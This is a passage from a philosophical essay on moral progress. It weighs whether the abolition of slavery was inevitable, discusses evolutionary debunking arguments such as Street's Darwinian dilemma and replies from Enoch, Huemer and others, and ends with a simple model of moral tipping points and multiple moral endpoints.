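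A better case that abolition was inevitable starts from democracy. Brown doubts that growing wealth generally makes people's values more liberal, since the richest nations in eighteenth-century Europe were deeply committed to slavery. But he allows that giving more people a say in politics may have weakened slavery in some places, because the new voters were often rich enough to take part in politics but not to own slaves. The Reform Act fits this pattern, but the early United States gave the vote to many white men who owned no slaves, and slavery there expanded for decades. The Netherlands, a wealthy commercial country, never had a mass movement like Britain's and kept slavery in its Caribbean colonies until 1863.

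The other good case starts with enslaved people, who resisted slavery wherever it existed. Owners in the Americas punished resistance with mutilation and death, and no revolt had permanently ended slavery before 1791, when slaves rose up in Saint-Domingue, then the richest colony in the region. Two years later, French officials there declared the slaves free, partly to win their help against Britain and Spain, and in 1794 the government in Paris extended emancipation to its other colonies. Napoleon later sent an army to regain control, but the former slaves defeated it and founded Haiti in 1804.

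Haiti counts against Brown's statement that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force. When slavery ended there, Britain hadn't yet abolished even its slave trade, and in the 1790s it sent troops to seize the colony, then called Saint-Domingue, and preserve slavery. Brown's statement is more plausible for the countries that abolished slavery later.

It is harder to say whether Haiti's revolution makes abolition look inevitable. Revolts put pressure on slaveholders in every generation, so a chance for one to succeed was always likely to come. But this chance came partly because revolution had divided the free population, and thousands of years of earlier revolts had ended differently. A successful revolt in one place could also strengthen slavery in another. When Saint-Domingue stopped exporting sugar, planters in Cuba took over much of its market and imported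 more slaves.

Brown's more cautious view seems right. Nothing guaranteed that a movement would start in the 1780s, and without it millions more people would probably have lived and died as slaves. Nobody has ruled out MacAskill's claim that slavery might have survived to the present, but the history doesn't establish it. It is also unclear how much depended on individuals. Brown thinks Clarkson was the most important person in the English movement, but also that Britain might still have had a different kind of antislavery movement if Clarkson had died of smallpox at six.

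### Learning from the people one has wronged

John Newton captained slave ships in the 1750s and later wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace". Anderson uses his life to introduce a lecture on moral progress, according to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*. Newton was deeply religious but had no scruples about his work at the time. He knew his Bible well and had plenty of time to think after his last voyage, but he looked back on the work with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade. He published his account of it in 1788, more than thirty years after that voyage.

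Anderson thinks we should expect this when the powerful work out their duties on their own. They reason in their own favour, often without noticing, and the friends they consult tend to share their interests. A slaveholder who asks other slaveholders what he owes his slaves won't hear the best objections. The slaves could tell him, but he can ignore them. So in her view, moral learning needed contention, meaning petitions, strikes, escapes and other actions that force the powerful to answer the people they have wronged.

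Events after emancipation support her. Brown notes that the abolitionists rarely asked enslaved people what they wanted, and that nearly all expected the freed slaves to keep working much as before. In Jamaica, many left the plantations as soon as they could and farmed small plots of their own, which planters called laziness. If freedom includes choosing one's own work, the freed people understood it better than many of the abolitionists did.

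Her argument fits the Act of 1807 less well, because most of the pressure on Parliament came from British people who had never been slaves and had only heard that something terrible was happening overseas. Some came from people who had been slaves. Olaudah Equiano, a former slave, had published a widely read autobiography in 1789, and members of Parliament knew what had happened in Haiti. But people can apparently learn some moral lessons at second hand, especially when they have no financial reason to resist them.

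Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, also tries to avoid a circular argument. If we call abolition progress because slavery is wrong, we assume the answer we wanted to test, so she suggests looking at how the change came about. If a society changed its norms by reducing bias or trying out new ways of living, we have reason to think the new norms are better, just as we trust a scientific result more when researchers have guarded against bias.

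But some contention makes things worse. After the American Civil War, white Southerners fought the new order with lynchings and fraud, and by the early twentieth century they had taken the vote from most Black citizens. Anderson can say that this wasn't learning, because it silenced people instead of hearing them. This is a good reply, but it relies on the principle that everyone a norm affects should have a say in it, which a planter would have rejected. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she describes her approach to what people owe each other as broadly contractualist, which roughly means that norms must be acceptable to everyone who has to live under them. So her test for progress assumes a principle that makes slavery very hard to defend, even though it doesn't assume that slavery is wrong.

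Julia Hermann, a philosopher in the Netherlands, argues in *The dynamics of moral progress* (2019) that progress comes mainly from changes in the economic and social conditions in which people make moral judgements, and in what they are able to know. She is responding to Michele Moody-Adams, who thinks that people typically gain a moral insight first and then build it into their institutions. In Justice Everywhere's *Moral progress in beliefs and practices*, Hermann adds that beliefs and practices influence each other. Lawmakers and teachers apply philosophers' insights, but they also often discover what justice requires by trying to put it into practice.

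The Quakers provide something close to a test of Hermann's view, because the same religious arguments had very different effects in Pennsylvania and Barbados. In Pennsylvania, slaves were a small part of the population and did much the same work as poor white people, so a Quaker could give up slavery without giving up his way of life. Barbados also had many Quakers in the late seventeenth century, with the same beliefs about peace and equality, but the whole island depended on slaves and sugar. Some Quakers there objected to slavery too, but others soon silenced them, and Barbados never produced an important abolitionist movement.

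But conditions can't be the whole explanation. The Quakers' neighbours in Pennsylvania lived in the same economy and were slower to organise against slavery. This seems to be because Quakers held beliefs that slavery obviously violated and had a habit of letting dissenters speak.

### An experiment on argument and behaviour

Brown often compares slavery with eating meat. He says he can't defend eating as much meat as he does, but he eats it anyway. Many philosophers seem to be in the same position. They are much more likely than other professors to say that eating meat is wrong, but they report eating it about as often. One might conclude that moral arguments change only what people say.

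In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) tested whether a class on the ethics of meat would lead students to buy less of it. Cokelet and Singer predicted that it would, but Schwitzgebel, who had studied the behaviour of philosophers, predicted no detectable effect.

The experiment involved 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside, in 2017. For one week, about half the discussion groups read an article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that enjoying the taste of meat doesn't justify the suffering involved in producing it. The rest, the control group, read Singer's argument for giving money to charity instead of spending it on luxuries. Each group discussed its article for fifty minutes and could also watch a video. The researchers then examined 13,642 campus food purchases by 495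 of the students, focusing on purchases of at least $4.99 to exclude small snacks.

Before the class, 52% of these larger purchases in each group contained meat. Afterwards, the figure fell to 45% among students who had studied meat and stayed at 52% in the control group. So the class seems to have prevented about one meat purchase in eight, and the effect lasted at least several weeks. The drop came from many students cutting down a little. The researchers found only one student who clearly seemed to have turned vegetarian.

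The argument itself may not have caused this. After the class, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the others, but students' opinions predicted their purchases only weakly. All the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions were vegetarians, so some students may have been following their example. Others may have reacted to the video of factory farms. The researchers also couldn't assign students to groups entirely at random. When they gave students $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant, 10% of each group chose a meal without meat, though students used only a third of the vouchers.

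Singer's argument about charity had no such success. The students who read it were slightly less inclined than the others to say they planned to avoid spending large sums on luxuries. Perhaps they resented the criticism or realised how much they would have to give up.

The result about meat held up in a second experiment. In Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer's *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, 730 students read Rachels's article, and half of them also watched a video. Meat fell from 51% to 42% of the larger purchases. But other attempts at persuasion have done worse. *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem* reports a meta-analysis that found no persuasive message to be a well-validated way to reduce consumption of meat and animal products. The analysis covered 41 trials with about 87,000 participants, and the average effects were very small, according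 to Faunalytics' *Convincing People To Stop Eating Meat Isn’t Easy*. Jan (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"*, objects that the analysis has serious flaws, including guesswork in calculating some effects.

The classroom experiments therefore show that moral teaching can change behaviour, at least among Californian students when the change is easy. A student who skipped the chicken could buy a cheese quesadilla at the same counter, so her choice was more like that of the householder in Nottingham than that of a planter in Barbados.

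### Whether argument was necessary or sufficient

Argument alone was not enough to end slavery. Gregory's sermon was fourteen centuries old when the London committee first met, and the Quakers of Barbados had heard much the same case as those of Pennsylvania. Even people who accept a moral conclusion may see no point in publicising it. *Does Moral Philosophy Drive Moral Progress?* gives the example of the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who thought women should have the vote but left them out of his proposals because he expected ridicule. He also wrote essays against the laws that made sodomy a crime but never published them.

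Rebels can end slavery in one place without persuading their owners that it is wrong, as they did in Saint-Domingue. But force alone doesn't explain why people with nothing to gain would want to end slavery everywhere. The West African princes regained their own freedom and went back to selling other people. A campaign like Clarkson's required someone to think that nobody should be a slave, and others to hear that idea and find it plausible. Pitt's death in 1806 helped the abolitionists only because some of the politicians who then came to power already believed in their cause.

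So argument was probably necessary for the kind of abolition Britain brought about, though slavery could have ended in other ways without it. A commenter on the essay about Bentham suggests that economic circumstances limit which moral views people can act on, and that moral ideas make a difference within those limits. The British case fits this well and supports a modest version of the claim that societies improve because they reason better, since the reasoning mattered but could succeed only after a war, a change of government and a wider electorate.

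Nearly every country now condemns slavery, but British diplomats and warships pressed Portugal, France and the Netherlands to give up the slave trade. Brown doubts that these countries would have acted without that pressure. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence that separate societies work out the same answer than it would be if each had reached its view independently.

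## Whether moral beliefs track moral truth, given where they come from

A householder in Nottingham who signed a petition against slavery probably found it obvious that nobody should chain people in the hold of a ship, and hadn't derived that opinion from axioms. Even the most careful reflection has to begin with judgements like this, and they have causes. Humans evolved to feel pity, and the householder's parents and church taught him whom to pity.

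Learning what caused a belief is sometimes a reason to give it up. Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, imagines finding out that a capricious hypnotist put your moral beliefs into your head. They might still happen to be true, but you would have no reason to think so. People who make debunking arguments claim that we are in a similar position, because the real causes of our moral beliefs give us no reason to think those beliefs are true.

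### Street's Darwinian dilemma

The best-known argument of this kind comes from Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. It goes roughly like this:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
2. If realism is true, some things are valuable independently of what anyone values.
3. Either selection's influence on us has some relation to these independent truths, or it has none.
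4. If it has none, it would be a huge coincidence if our values were mostly true, so they probably aren't.
5. If it has some relation, selection must have favoured ancestors who could grasp the truths.
6. But that is a poor scientific hypothesis, because a better one is available.
7. So realists must either conclude that most of our values are probably mistaken or accept a poor scientific hypothesis.

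Street thinks we should reject realism instead. She supports the first premise by arguing that some values would have been fatal. Animals that saw danger as a reason to do something, for example, would have run off cliffs. Nearly everywhere, people think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that a favour deserves a favour in return. Biologists can explain both tendencies, since relatives share genes and those who return favours tend to receive more of them. Chimpanzees also help others who have groomed them. If most people thought a favour was a reason to harm whoever did it, that would be strong evidence against Street.

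She thinks we inherit cruder tendencies shaped by selection, such as feeling drawn to help someone who has helped us, rather than the judgement that we should return favours. People later built judgements on these tendencies, and sometimes decided to resist the tendencies. But if the tendencies had been different, the judgements probably would have been too. A male lion often kills cubs that another male fathered, and their mother soon mates with him. If we had evolved like lions, we might have objected less to infanticide.

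Street illustrates the fourth premise by imagining someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. They might get there, but only by luck. One objection is that people can steer by reasoning about their values. Street replies that we can only test some values against others. When Maya asked whether distance matters morally, for example, she had to rely on her other judgements about what she owed to children. If selection distorted all of these judgements, she was checking distorted judgements against other distorted ones.

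Katia Vavova has questioned how we could know that natural selection led us away from moral truth. If we may use our moral beliefs, such as that pain is bad and that children matter, selection seems to have led us fairly close to the truth. If we may not use any of them, we don't know what the moral truth is, so we can't say that selection led us away from it. Street relies on the vast number of possible values, most of which must be false if realism is true. This repeats the lottery argument, so Chappell's objection to its odds applies here too.

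The sixth premise is about biology. Noticing a fire or a predator clearly helped our ancestors. It is harder to see how noticing an independent moral truth would have helped them, since people don't physically encounter such truths. A simpler hypothesis is that parents who felt they should look after their children did so, and therefore left more descendants, whether or not the feeling was correct. An explanation of this kind also accounts for people's tendency to treat outsiders badly. Realists can hardly say that we evolved this tendency because outsiders really do matter less.

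Artiga (2015) argues in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* that the main objections to the idea that moral attitudes track moral facts are flawed. The idea is easiest to defend if moral facts are natural facts, such as facts about what allows people to live together peacefully, because grasping those could have helped our ancestors. Street thinks this only postpones the problem, because someone has to judge which natural facts are the moral ones, and natural selection has influenced that judgement too.

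Anti-realists avoid the dilemma because they deny that anything is valuable independently of what anyone values. On Street's view, natural selection shaped our attitudes and our attitudes determine what is valuable for us, so it is no coincidence that what we value matches what is valuable for us. A drawback is that, on this view, intelligent lions with coherent values might have good reason to kill cubs.

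Street's argument may also prove too much. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a course handout, describes a common objection that if the argument refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief. Selection presumably influenced what we count as evidence, but most people find it absurd to say that what we have reason to believe depends on our attitudes. Street accepts that it does. Anyone who finds this incredible should suspect that one of her premises is false, though the objection doesn't show which.

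### The value of survival

Enoch, who also criticised constitutivism, offered realists a reply in 2010. He accepts that selection didn't favour our ancestors for seeing moral truths. But two things can match without either causing the other, as two clocks agree if the same person set them both. Enoch suggests that a third fact links our values with the truth:

1. Survival is generally good.
2. Selection favoured creatures whose values led them to do things that helped them survive.
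3. So selection favoured values that led creatures towards something good.
4. So it is no great coincidence that many of our values are roughly correct.

The obvious worry is that the first step is a value judgement that selection would have led us to accept whether or not it was true. An intelligent lion could argue in the same way that spreading his own offspring is good, that selection made lions value this, and that lions are therefore good judges of value. Michelle Dyke calls such replies "bad bootstrapping". The lion seems to be doing something similar to the man Wittgenstein imagined, who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true.

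A realist can answer, much as Chappell did, that we can't defend our most basic beliefs without relying on them. We can't defend eyesight without using it either, but eyesight could have failed our tests. Someone who sees badly walks into doors, whereas nothing that happens to Enoch would show him that survival isn't good.

Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists have a defensible answer to Street both if a certain normative claim is true and if it is false. If he is right, realists don't have to know beforehand whether the claim is true. They may still have to worry about whether it is, but Skarsaune thinks Street's dilemma adds nothing to the worries they already had.

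Enoch's reply shows that evolution and realism are compatible, and that someone who is already confident that survival is good needn't abandon that belief after learning about evolution. He admits that some luck remains, since selection might have pushed us towards something worthless. But his reply supports less of morality than it may seem to. Loyalty to one's own group probably helped people survive at least as much as pity for strangers did. We would need further moral beliefs to decide which of these to trust when they conflict, and we can't derive those beliefs from the value of survival.

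### Whether benevolence escapes

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, in a 2012 article on Sidgwick, concede more to Street. They accept that evolution casts doubt on many moral beliefs, but make an exception for Sidgwick's principle of benevolence, which says that each person should count anyone else's good as much as their own. Natural selection would have worked against this attitude, since a parent who cared as much about other people's children as their own would have left fewer descendants. So if thoughtful people accept the principle anyway, something other than natural selection must explain why.

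De Lazari-Radek and Singer think we could have come to accept universal benevolence through reason. Selection favoured the ability to reason because it helped people find food and avoid danger, but physicists now use the same ability to study distant galaxies, something that did nothing to help our ancestors survive. Reason might also let us see that one person's good matters no more than another's. They use this idea to settle the conflict between egoism and benevolence, which Sidgwick couldn't resolve. They argue that egoism is suspect because selection easily explains why people feel entitled to put themselves first, and they see no such explanation for benevolence.

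This is less obviously circular than Enoch's reply, because it starts with a claim about psychology. But the lack of an evolutionary explanation isn't evidence that a belief is true. One of Street's examples of a value that people don't have is that an object's being purple is a reason to scream at it. If someone found this self-evident, their belief would be hard to explain by natural selection, but that wouldn't make it more credible. De Lazari-Radek and Singer therefore also require that the principle still seem self-evident after careful reflection and that other careful thinkers agree, though Sidgwick's problem was that careful thinkers could be egoists.

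We may also be able to explain benevolence without supposing that reason reveals a moral truth. Suppose evolution makes a mother love her own child and dislike unfair treatment. She then notices that the child next door can suffer in the same way, and she can't find a difference that justifies caring so much less. If she also heard in church every Sunday that she should love her neighbour, we can explain her benevolence by these influences. Street would say that she had used some contaminated judgments to assess others.

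We also can't apply the principle until we know what is good for people. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think that pleasure is good and pain is bad, but natural selection would make almost any animal hate pain. They can answer that we know how bad pain is from feeling it, not from an instinct that might mislead us. Still, an animal that evolved to avoid injury would presumably feel just as sure that pain was bad even if there were no independent moral facts.

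Their comparison with physics therefore holds only in part. Reason can show the mother that her attitudes to the two children are inconsistent. But she needs a premise about value to conclude that caring about both is correct and caring about neither is a mistake. De Lazari-Radek and Singer have to assume that reason can supply that premise, which is what the debunkers doubted.

### Huemer's evidence from history

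Huemer thinks the most important fact about moral beliefs is how they have changed, and that debunkers have overlooked it. He argues that the world has been moving towards liberalism, by which he means recognising people as moral equals, respecting their dignity and opposing needless violence and coercion.

He cites estimates that between 10% and 30% of people in some early societies were killed by others. The murder rate in Europe fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Medieval authorities executed people for stealing cabbages and tortured suspected witches until they named others. No country in 1800 was a democracy by modern standards, but about half were when he wrote. Slavery is now illegal in every country.

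Much of this evidence is about behaviour, and better policing could reduce murder without improving anyone's moral beliefs. But Huemer points out that attitudes have changed too. In 1804 the vice president of the United States killed a former treasury secretary in a duel over some disparaging remarks. It is hard to imagine respectable politicians doing this now.

Huemer argues that evolution can't explain the shift toward liberal values. If these values always helped people reproduce, they should have appeared long before recorded history. If they didn't, selection explains only the illiberal values that Huemer already rejects. Genes also change too slowly to explain the shift, even if liberal values recently became useful. Racial segregation, for example, lost its respectability in the United States within a few decades, and the reason wasn't that racists had fewer children. One objection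 is that the same genes might make people liberal when they are rich and secure. Huemer replies that aristocrats used to be rich and secure, yet they oppressed everyone else.

He also doubts that cultures drifted towards liberalism by accident, because the changes have gone on for centuries and all fit a single moral outlook. He thinks they have happened because liberalism is correct and people have gradually come to see this.

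Huemer's argument requires only that a few people be slightly less biased than their neighbours, not that anyone see the moral truth clearly. John Locke, for instance, argued that a state should tolerate different religions but not atheists, because he thought an atheist's oath meant nothing. Once people had accepted toleration for believers, later reformers could more easily ask whether it should cover atheists. Huemer thinks reformers tend to win because they are more rational than their opponents and more likely to be writers, professors or leaders.

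If moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, and people tend to abolish what they consider unjust, we should expect an unjust practice to disappear eventually. This can explain how the injustice of slavery helped to end it without exerting some mysterious force on slaveholders. Huemer compares this with mathematics, where we learn about numbers even though they don't exert force on anything.

The doubtful part of Huemer's argument is his claim that moral beliefs tend to become more accurate. Clever and influential reformers have also done great harm. In the early twentieth century, many American scientists and professors supported eugenics, and state governments sterilised tens of thousands of people under laws that reformers had promoted. Huemer can reply that later generations corrected the mistake, but he then needs a reason to think that the correction, rather than the original reform,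 is typical of how moral beliefs change.

### What surveys of values show

Historical evidence about attitudes comes mostly from the people who left records. Since 1981, the World Values Survey has asked ordinary people about their values in almost 100 countries, which together have about 90% of the world's population. *Vindicating Moral Progress?*, a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, discusses the survey's findings on "emancipative" values, which include freedom of choice, equal opportunity and tolerance of other people's ways of life. Support for these values has risen over forty years in nearly every country surveyed.

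But countries still differ widely. Average support in Sweden is three times as high as in Nigeria. In a 2020 Pew Research Center study, 94% of Swedes said society should accept homosexuality, compared with 7% of Nigerians.

Support for a value can also rise everywhere without converging. If support for tolerance goes from 60 to 80 in one country and from 20 to 25 in another, the gap between them grows from 40 to 55. Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev found something like this in 2024, when they compared 76 countries using survey data up to 2022. The countries' values had moved further apart overall, especially on tolerance and self-expression, and the widest split was between rich Western countries and the rest. Huemer can reply that the countries are moving in the same direction and some are further along. But that is less impressive than the agreement he finds among astronomers in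 Egypt, Japan and Venezuela.

A country's wealth, education and access to information predict its support for emancipative values better than its main religion or location does. This suggests that economic development may increase this support. People who don't have to worry about their next meal may care more about choosing how to live and be less hostile to neighbours who live differently. This explanation fits Hermann's view that social and economic conditions are the main cause of moral progress.

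The philosopher Nicholas Smyth uses the same evidence to support liberal values. We wouldn't expect poor, uneducated and isolated people to make the most progress in mathematics or physics, and he sees no reason why those conditions should be better for moral knowledge. If education and information make people more liberal, this seems to count in favour of liberalism. Smyth's argument doesn't assume that liberal values are correct.

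But education can also make people better at defending their own interests. Many planters owned good libraries, and the aristocrats Huemer describes had tutors. A physicist who favours his own theory will run into difficulty when an experiment contradicts it, but a comfortable person who favours his own class may never notice the mistake. Smyth's argument therefore depends on moral knowledge being enough like scientific knowledge, which was already in dispute.

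### Self-interest, empathy and powerful states

Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, offers a single explanation for the changes that Huemer lists. People don't like others to enslave, torture or conquer them, and prefer to have some say in how they live. When the majority gains enough power, it demands better treatment. If he is right, opinion has moved the same way on so many issues because in each case large numbers of people had something to gain.

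He thinks this happened before history began. Nomadic foragers observed by anthropologists in the twentieth century didn't let any man give orders to another, and they shared the meat of large animals. If our ancestors lived like this, people were fairly equal for most of human existence, at least within their own groups. Then farming produced larger populations, armies and kings, which made it much harder for ordinary people to gang up on a bully. Moral opinion would therefore have moved away from equality for thousands of years and then partly back, a pattern not much like the history of physics.

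These foragers were hardly liberal towards their neighbours. In one survey of such societies, war caused between 8% and 59% of male deaths. But modern people also care much less about foreigners than about fellow citizens. In 2017 a majority of likely voters in the United States thought the government spent too much on foreign aid, which took less than 1% of the federal budget, and only 6% thought it spent too little. If people were simply coming to see that all human beings matter equally, we might expect more concern for those who can't vote. Huemer can answer that the bias against foreigners will take longer to overcome.

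Self-interest doesn't explain why British householders signed petitions for people they would never meet. Cofnas adds that humans naturally empathise with suffering, at least when they aren't afraid, and that life in peaceful societies makes them more sensitive to it. Harriet Beecher Stowe said she wrote *Uncle Tom's Cabin* to awaken sympathy for enslaved people, and it turned many readers against slavery.

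A realist might say that empathy is how we detect moral truth. Cofnas replies that we evolved to empathise because it helped our ancestors care for relatives and cooperate, so we can explain empathy without moral truth. This reply depends on Street's dilemma or something like it. Cofnas has therefore given debunkers an explanation of moral progress that they lacked, but not a separate reason to doubt our values. He himself says that the trend towards liberalism supports neither realism nor anti-realism.

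Powerful countries have also spread their values. The Allies occupied Japan and West Germany after the Second World War and helped establish democracies there. The European Union admits only countries that have abolished the death penalty. In *Explaining historical moral convergence*, Hopster (2019) argues that anti-realism explains the historical evidence better than Huemer's view does. He suggests that countries that trade and share information tend to conform to a common culture, and that this culture is now liberal partly by accident. To see whether countries become liberal independently, we would have to observe some that other countries had not influenced, and hardly any are left.

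### Two responses to the debate

Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, accepts much of Cofnas's story but thinks it supports a different kind of moral realism, in which moral truths may be truths about what serves people's interests in the long run. The oppressed have obvious reasons to want a more liberal society, and their oppressors eventually have reasons too, because oppressed people tend to revolt. On this view, people who gave up slavery out of self-interest were responding to a moral truth.

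Arvan's moral truths depend on people's aims, however, so his view isn't the kind of realism that Street attacks and Huemer defends. It also has trouble with oppressors who never suffer for what they do. Many planters died rich. Slavery might have ruined their great-grandchildren, but that would have been little comfort to the people the planters owned. Our captain can hand the runaway over and have nothing more to fear from him, so Arvan would need to show that doing so was against the captain's own interests, not just those of slaveholders in general.

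Leffler (2023), in *Contingency, Sociality, and Moral Progress*, agrees with Huemer that evolution is too remote to explain recent moral changes. He thinks using it to explain why someone supports social democracy is a little like citing the Big Bang. But he doesn't think this helps Huemer, because Street's dilemma can be restated with influences such as fashion, prejudice and group loyalty in place of natural selection. If these influences have nothing to do with independent moral facts, our beliefs are probably wrong. If they somehow lead us to the facts, we need a good explanation of how.

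Enoch's reply is harder to apply to moral beliefs that come from culture. All humans share one evolutionary history, so a single fact, such as the value of survival, might link that history with morality. But cultures can teach people almost anything, and it is hard to think of one fact that would make all this teaching tend to produce true moral beliefs.

Leffler also thinks Huemer's explanation is bad social science. If countries become more peaceful because trade makes people think better of each other, we can test this by checking whether peace follows trade. But Huemer doesn't say when reformers will grasp a moral truth, or how we could tell whether they have grasped one or are confidently mistaken. Views that tie moral facts more closely to our attitudes or to the natural world don't need this kind of intuition.

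This is a fair complaint about Huemer's theory, but Leffler doesn't support his own premise well enough. He calls an influence contingent if it may shape our attitudes without reliably connecting them to independent moral facts. Huemer would say that social learning does connect us to such facts when reformers start it, just as a schoolchild can learn the age of the Earth from a teacher who never measured it. Leffler can't rule this out by definition, so he has to rely on the claim that other explanations are better.

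### Judging the past by the values it gave us

When we say that moral beliefs have improved, we judge earlier beliefs by the ones history has left us with. Moral change would therefore look like progress to us even if values had changed at random.

If a society's values lay on a line, and each generation moved them one step left or right by tossing a coin, the typical distance between today's values and those of an earlier generation would be roughly the square root of the number of generations in between. Values from 100 generations ago would typically be about 10 steps from ours, those from 25 generations ago about 5, and those from 4 generations ago about 2. So over the course of history, people would seem to come steadily closer to our own opinions. People living 100 generations from now would see the same pattern leading to their own values, whatever those were.

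Huemer answers that real history doesn't look random, because opinion has moved in a consistent direction for so long. This answers the coin-toss objection well, but it doesn't show that the direction is right. A medieval monk could describe the same centuries as a steady decline, in which people stopped fasting, disobeyed their parents and lent money at interest. He would find these changes just as consistent, and could explain them all by saying that people had turned away from God.

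Huemer says it would be illegitimate to assume that our moral beliefs are correct and then conclude that our culture must be especially good at discovering moral truth. To avoid this, he argues that liberalism is coherent, initially plausible, and contrary to biases we would expect from evolution and culture. The last point is his best, because it gives some reason to trust liberals over the monk without assuming that liberalism is true. But rejecting one bias doesn't prove that we have no others, and the monk's vow of celibacy also went against a bias we would expect from evolution.

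### How anti-realists can speak of progress

Someone who rejects independent moral truths can still say that abolition was progress. The simplest way is to judge it openly by our own values. If moral truth depends on people's attitudes, progress can also mean getting closer to what those attitudes support, as the pebble-sorters did when they gave up heaps of 91. Leffler points out that the badness of slavery could then help to explain why people abolished it, even if our attitudes are what make it bad. An error theorist can't give this explanation, because she thinks there is no such badness.

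In *The Ethical Project* (2011), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argues that ethics began as a way of dealing with conflicts in small groups, where people cared about each other but often not enough. He sees moral rules as a kind of technology that improves by solving problems. We can say that a ship is better if it doesn't leak, without supposing that shipbuilders have been working towards a perfect ship. Likewise, we can say that a society has improved without comparing it to a moral truth that was there all along.

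People agree more easily about leaks than about moral problems. A planter thought runaways were a problem, and the Fugitive Slave Act was meant to solve it. In *Moral Progress* (2021), Kitcher answers that we should ask which problems people would recognise in a well-informed discussion where everyone affected took part and took each other's concerns seriously. They would hardly recognise the planter's problem if the discussion included the people he owned. Like Anderson's test for progress, Kitcher's assumes that everyone should have a say, so it already relies on substantial moral assumptions. Kitcher can accept this as long as he doesn't claim that the test would persuade every planter.

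In *Moral Teleology*, Sauer emphasises how societies store and pass on their moral improvements. Few people today could give a good argument against trial by torture, but they don't need one, because courts and laws already exclude it. Each generation can build on what earlier ones worked out. Sauer argues that realism can't account for this kind of progress.

On these accounts, we can criticise the slaveholders and explain why abolition made life better for the people they had owned. But if slaveholders had won everywhere and raised descendants with perfectly coherent values, those descendants might see the defeat of Clarkson's campaign as progress. Kitcher could object that the slaveholders had silenced the slaves, but the descendants might not see why that mattered. A realist would say the descendants were wrong whatever they cared about, though she would still have to explain how she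 knew.

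## Whether a civilisation's morality has one destination or several

If slaveholders had defeated Clarkson's campaign everywhere, their descendants might still have decided, after thousands of years of thinking about ethics, that slavery was wrong. The events of the 1780s would then have affected only how soon people condemned it. But the descendants might instead have kept finding better ways to reconcile slavery with their other values, in which case those events would have affected whether people ever condemned it.

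An attractor is a state that a system moves towards from many starting points, which together form its basin. Rain that falls on one side of a mountain ridge, for example, may flow into the Pacific, while rain that falls a metre away on the other side flows into the Atlantic. If moral views have only one attractor, every civilisation that survives long enough will end up there, but if they have several, a civilisation's final views will depend on where it started and what happened to it on the way.

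### A tipping point

A small model, with invented numbers, illustrates how this could work. Everyone in a society holds one of two values. Value A is that nobody may own a person, and value B is that some people may own others. Let x be the share of people who hold A. Each generation, x changes by

x(1 − x)[c(2x − 1) + b].

The number c measures how strongly people conform. Since 2x − 1 is positive when most people hold A and negative when most hold B, this part of the formula favours whichever value is already more popular. The number b is any steady advantage A has over B. The factor x(1 − x) makes change slow when nearly everyone agrees, because there are few people left to convert or few people to convert them.

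The share stays the same when the part in square brackets is zero, which happens at x = ½ − b/(2c). With c = 0.2 and b = 0.05, this tipping point is 0.375. If more than 37.5% of people hold A, it spreads until everyone does, and if fewer do, it dies out. After ten generations, a society that started at 40% has reached 44% and one that started at 35% has fallen to 32%, and a visitor might still think them fairly similar. After 36 generations, they are at 91% and 8%.

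If b is at least as large as c, the tipping point is zero or below. A then takes over if anyone holds it at the start, so there is only one destination.

The advantage b could arise because A is correct and careful people tend to notice, because people who hold A get rich and others copy them, or because people who hold A tend to win wars. The formula is the same in each case, so even if every society ended up with the same values, those values might be wrong. For example, if slaveholders had better cannon and this gave B the advantage, every society could end up holding B.

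Better arguments might also be too weak to overcome conformity. In the example, the society that started at 35% would abandon A even if b came entirely from the better arguments for A. Huemer thinks moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, so he needs that tendency to be strong enough to outweigh conformity, or else he needs societies to have started in the right basin.

A view can also gain an advantage too late to spread. Suppose a society has settled on B, and only 2% of people still hold A when A's advantage doubles to 0.1. The tipping point falls to 25%, but 2% is still too few for A to spread. However, the model assumes that everyone influences everyone else equally, and real dissenters can live among people who agree with them. The Pennsylvania Quakers made opposition to slavery normal within their own meetings while it was still unusual outside them.

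### Confucians and Taoists

Real moralities answer many questions. If ten questions each had two stable answers and none affected the others, there would be 1,024 possible destinations. *Are there Multiple Moral Endpoints?*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Vaniver, discusses what might reduce that number. It defines a moral endpoint as a point from which no further progress is possible by the standards held at that point. The descendants of the slaveholders would have reached one if they had examined their values as well as anyone could and found nothing to improve.

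Facts rule out some endpoints. Vaniver's example is the Chinese government advising the Cuban government to adopt market reforms. If markets are the right solution to some problem, a country that tries something else will probably notice that it isn't working, and change. So a morality that depends on a factual mistake is unlikely to last, unless it has also damaged people's ability to find the mistake.

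Other endpoints are impossible because their parts don't fit together. Confucians in ancient China valued the rites, which were traditional rules of conduct, but disagreed about whether people are naturally good, as Mencius thought, or naturally bad, as Xunzi thought. Vaniver combines the question of human nature with the question of whether to follow the rites, and finds that only two of the four possible views are coherent. One is that people are bad and the rites can improve them. The other is that people are good and should be left alone, which Vaniver calls Taoist while admitting that real Taoism is more complicated. If people are bad and the rites don't help, no advice can make them better, and if people are good, it is strange to let the rites overrule them.

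The example is slightly oversimplified. Someone can think human nature is good and still think it needs guidance, and Mencius valued the rites too. When a commenter asked whether Xunzi had argued this way, Vaniver replied that Xunzi's chapter was mostly about what people are like. Still, the example shows how an answer to one moral question can limit the answers to another.

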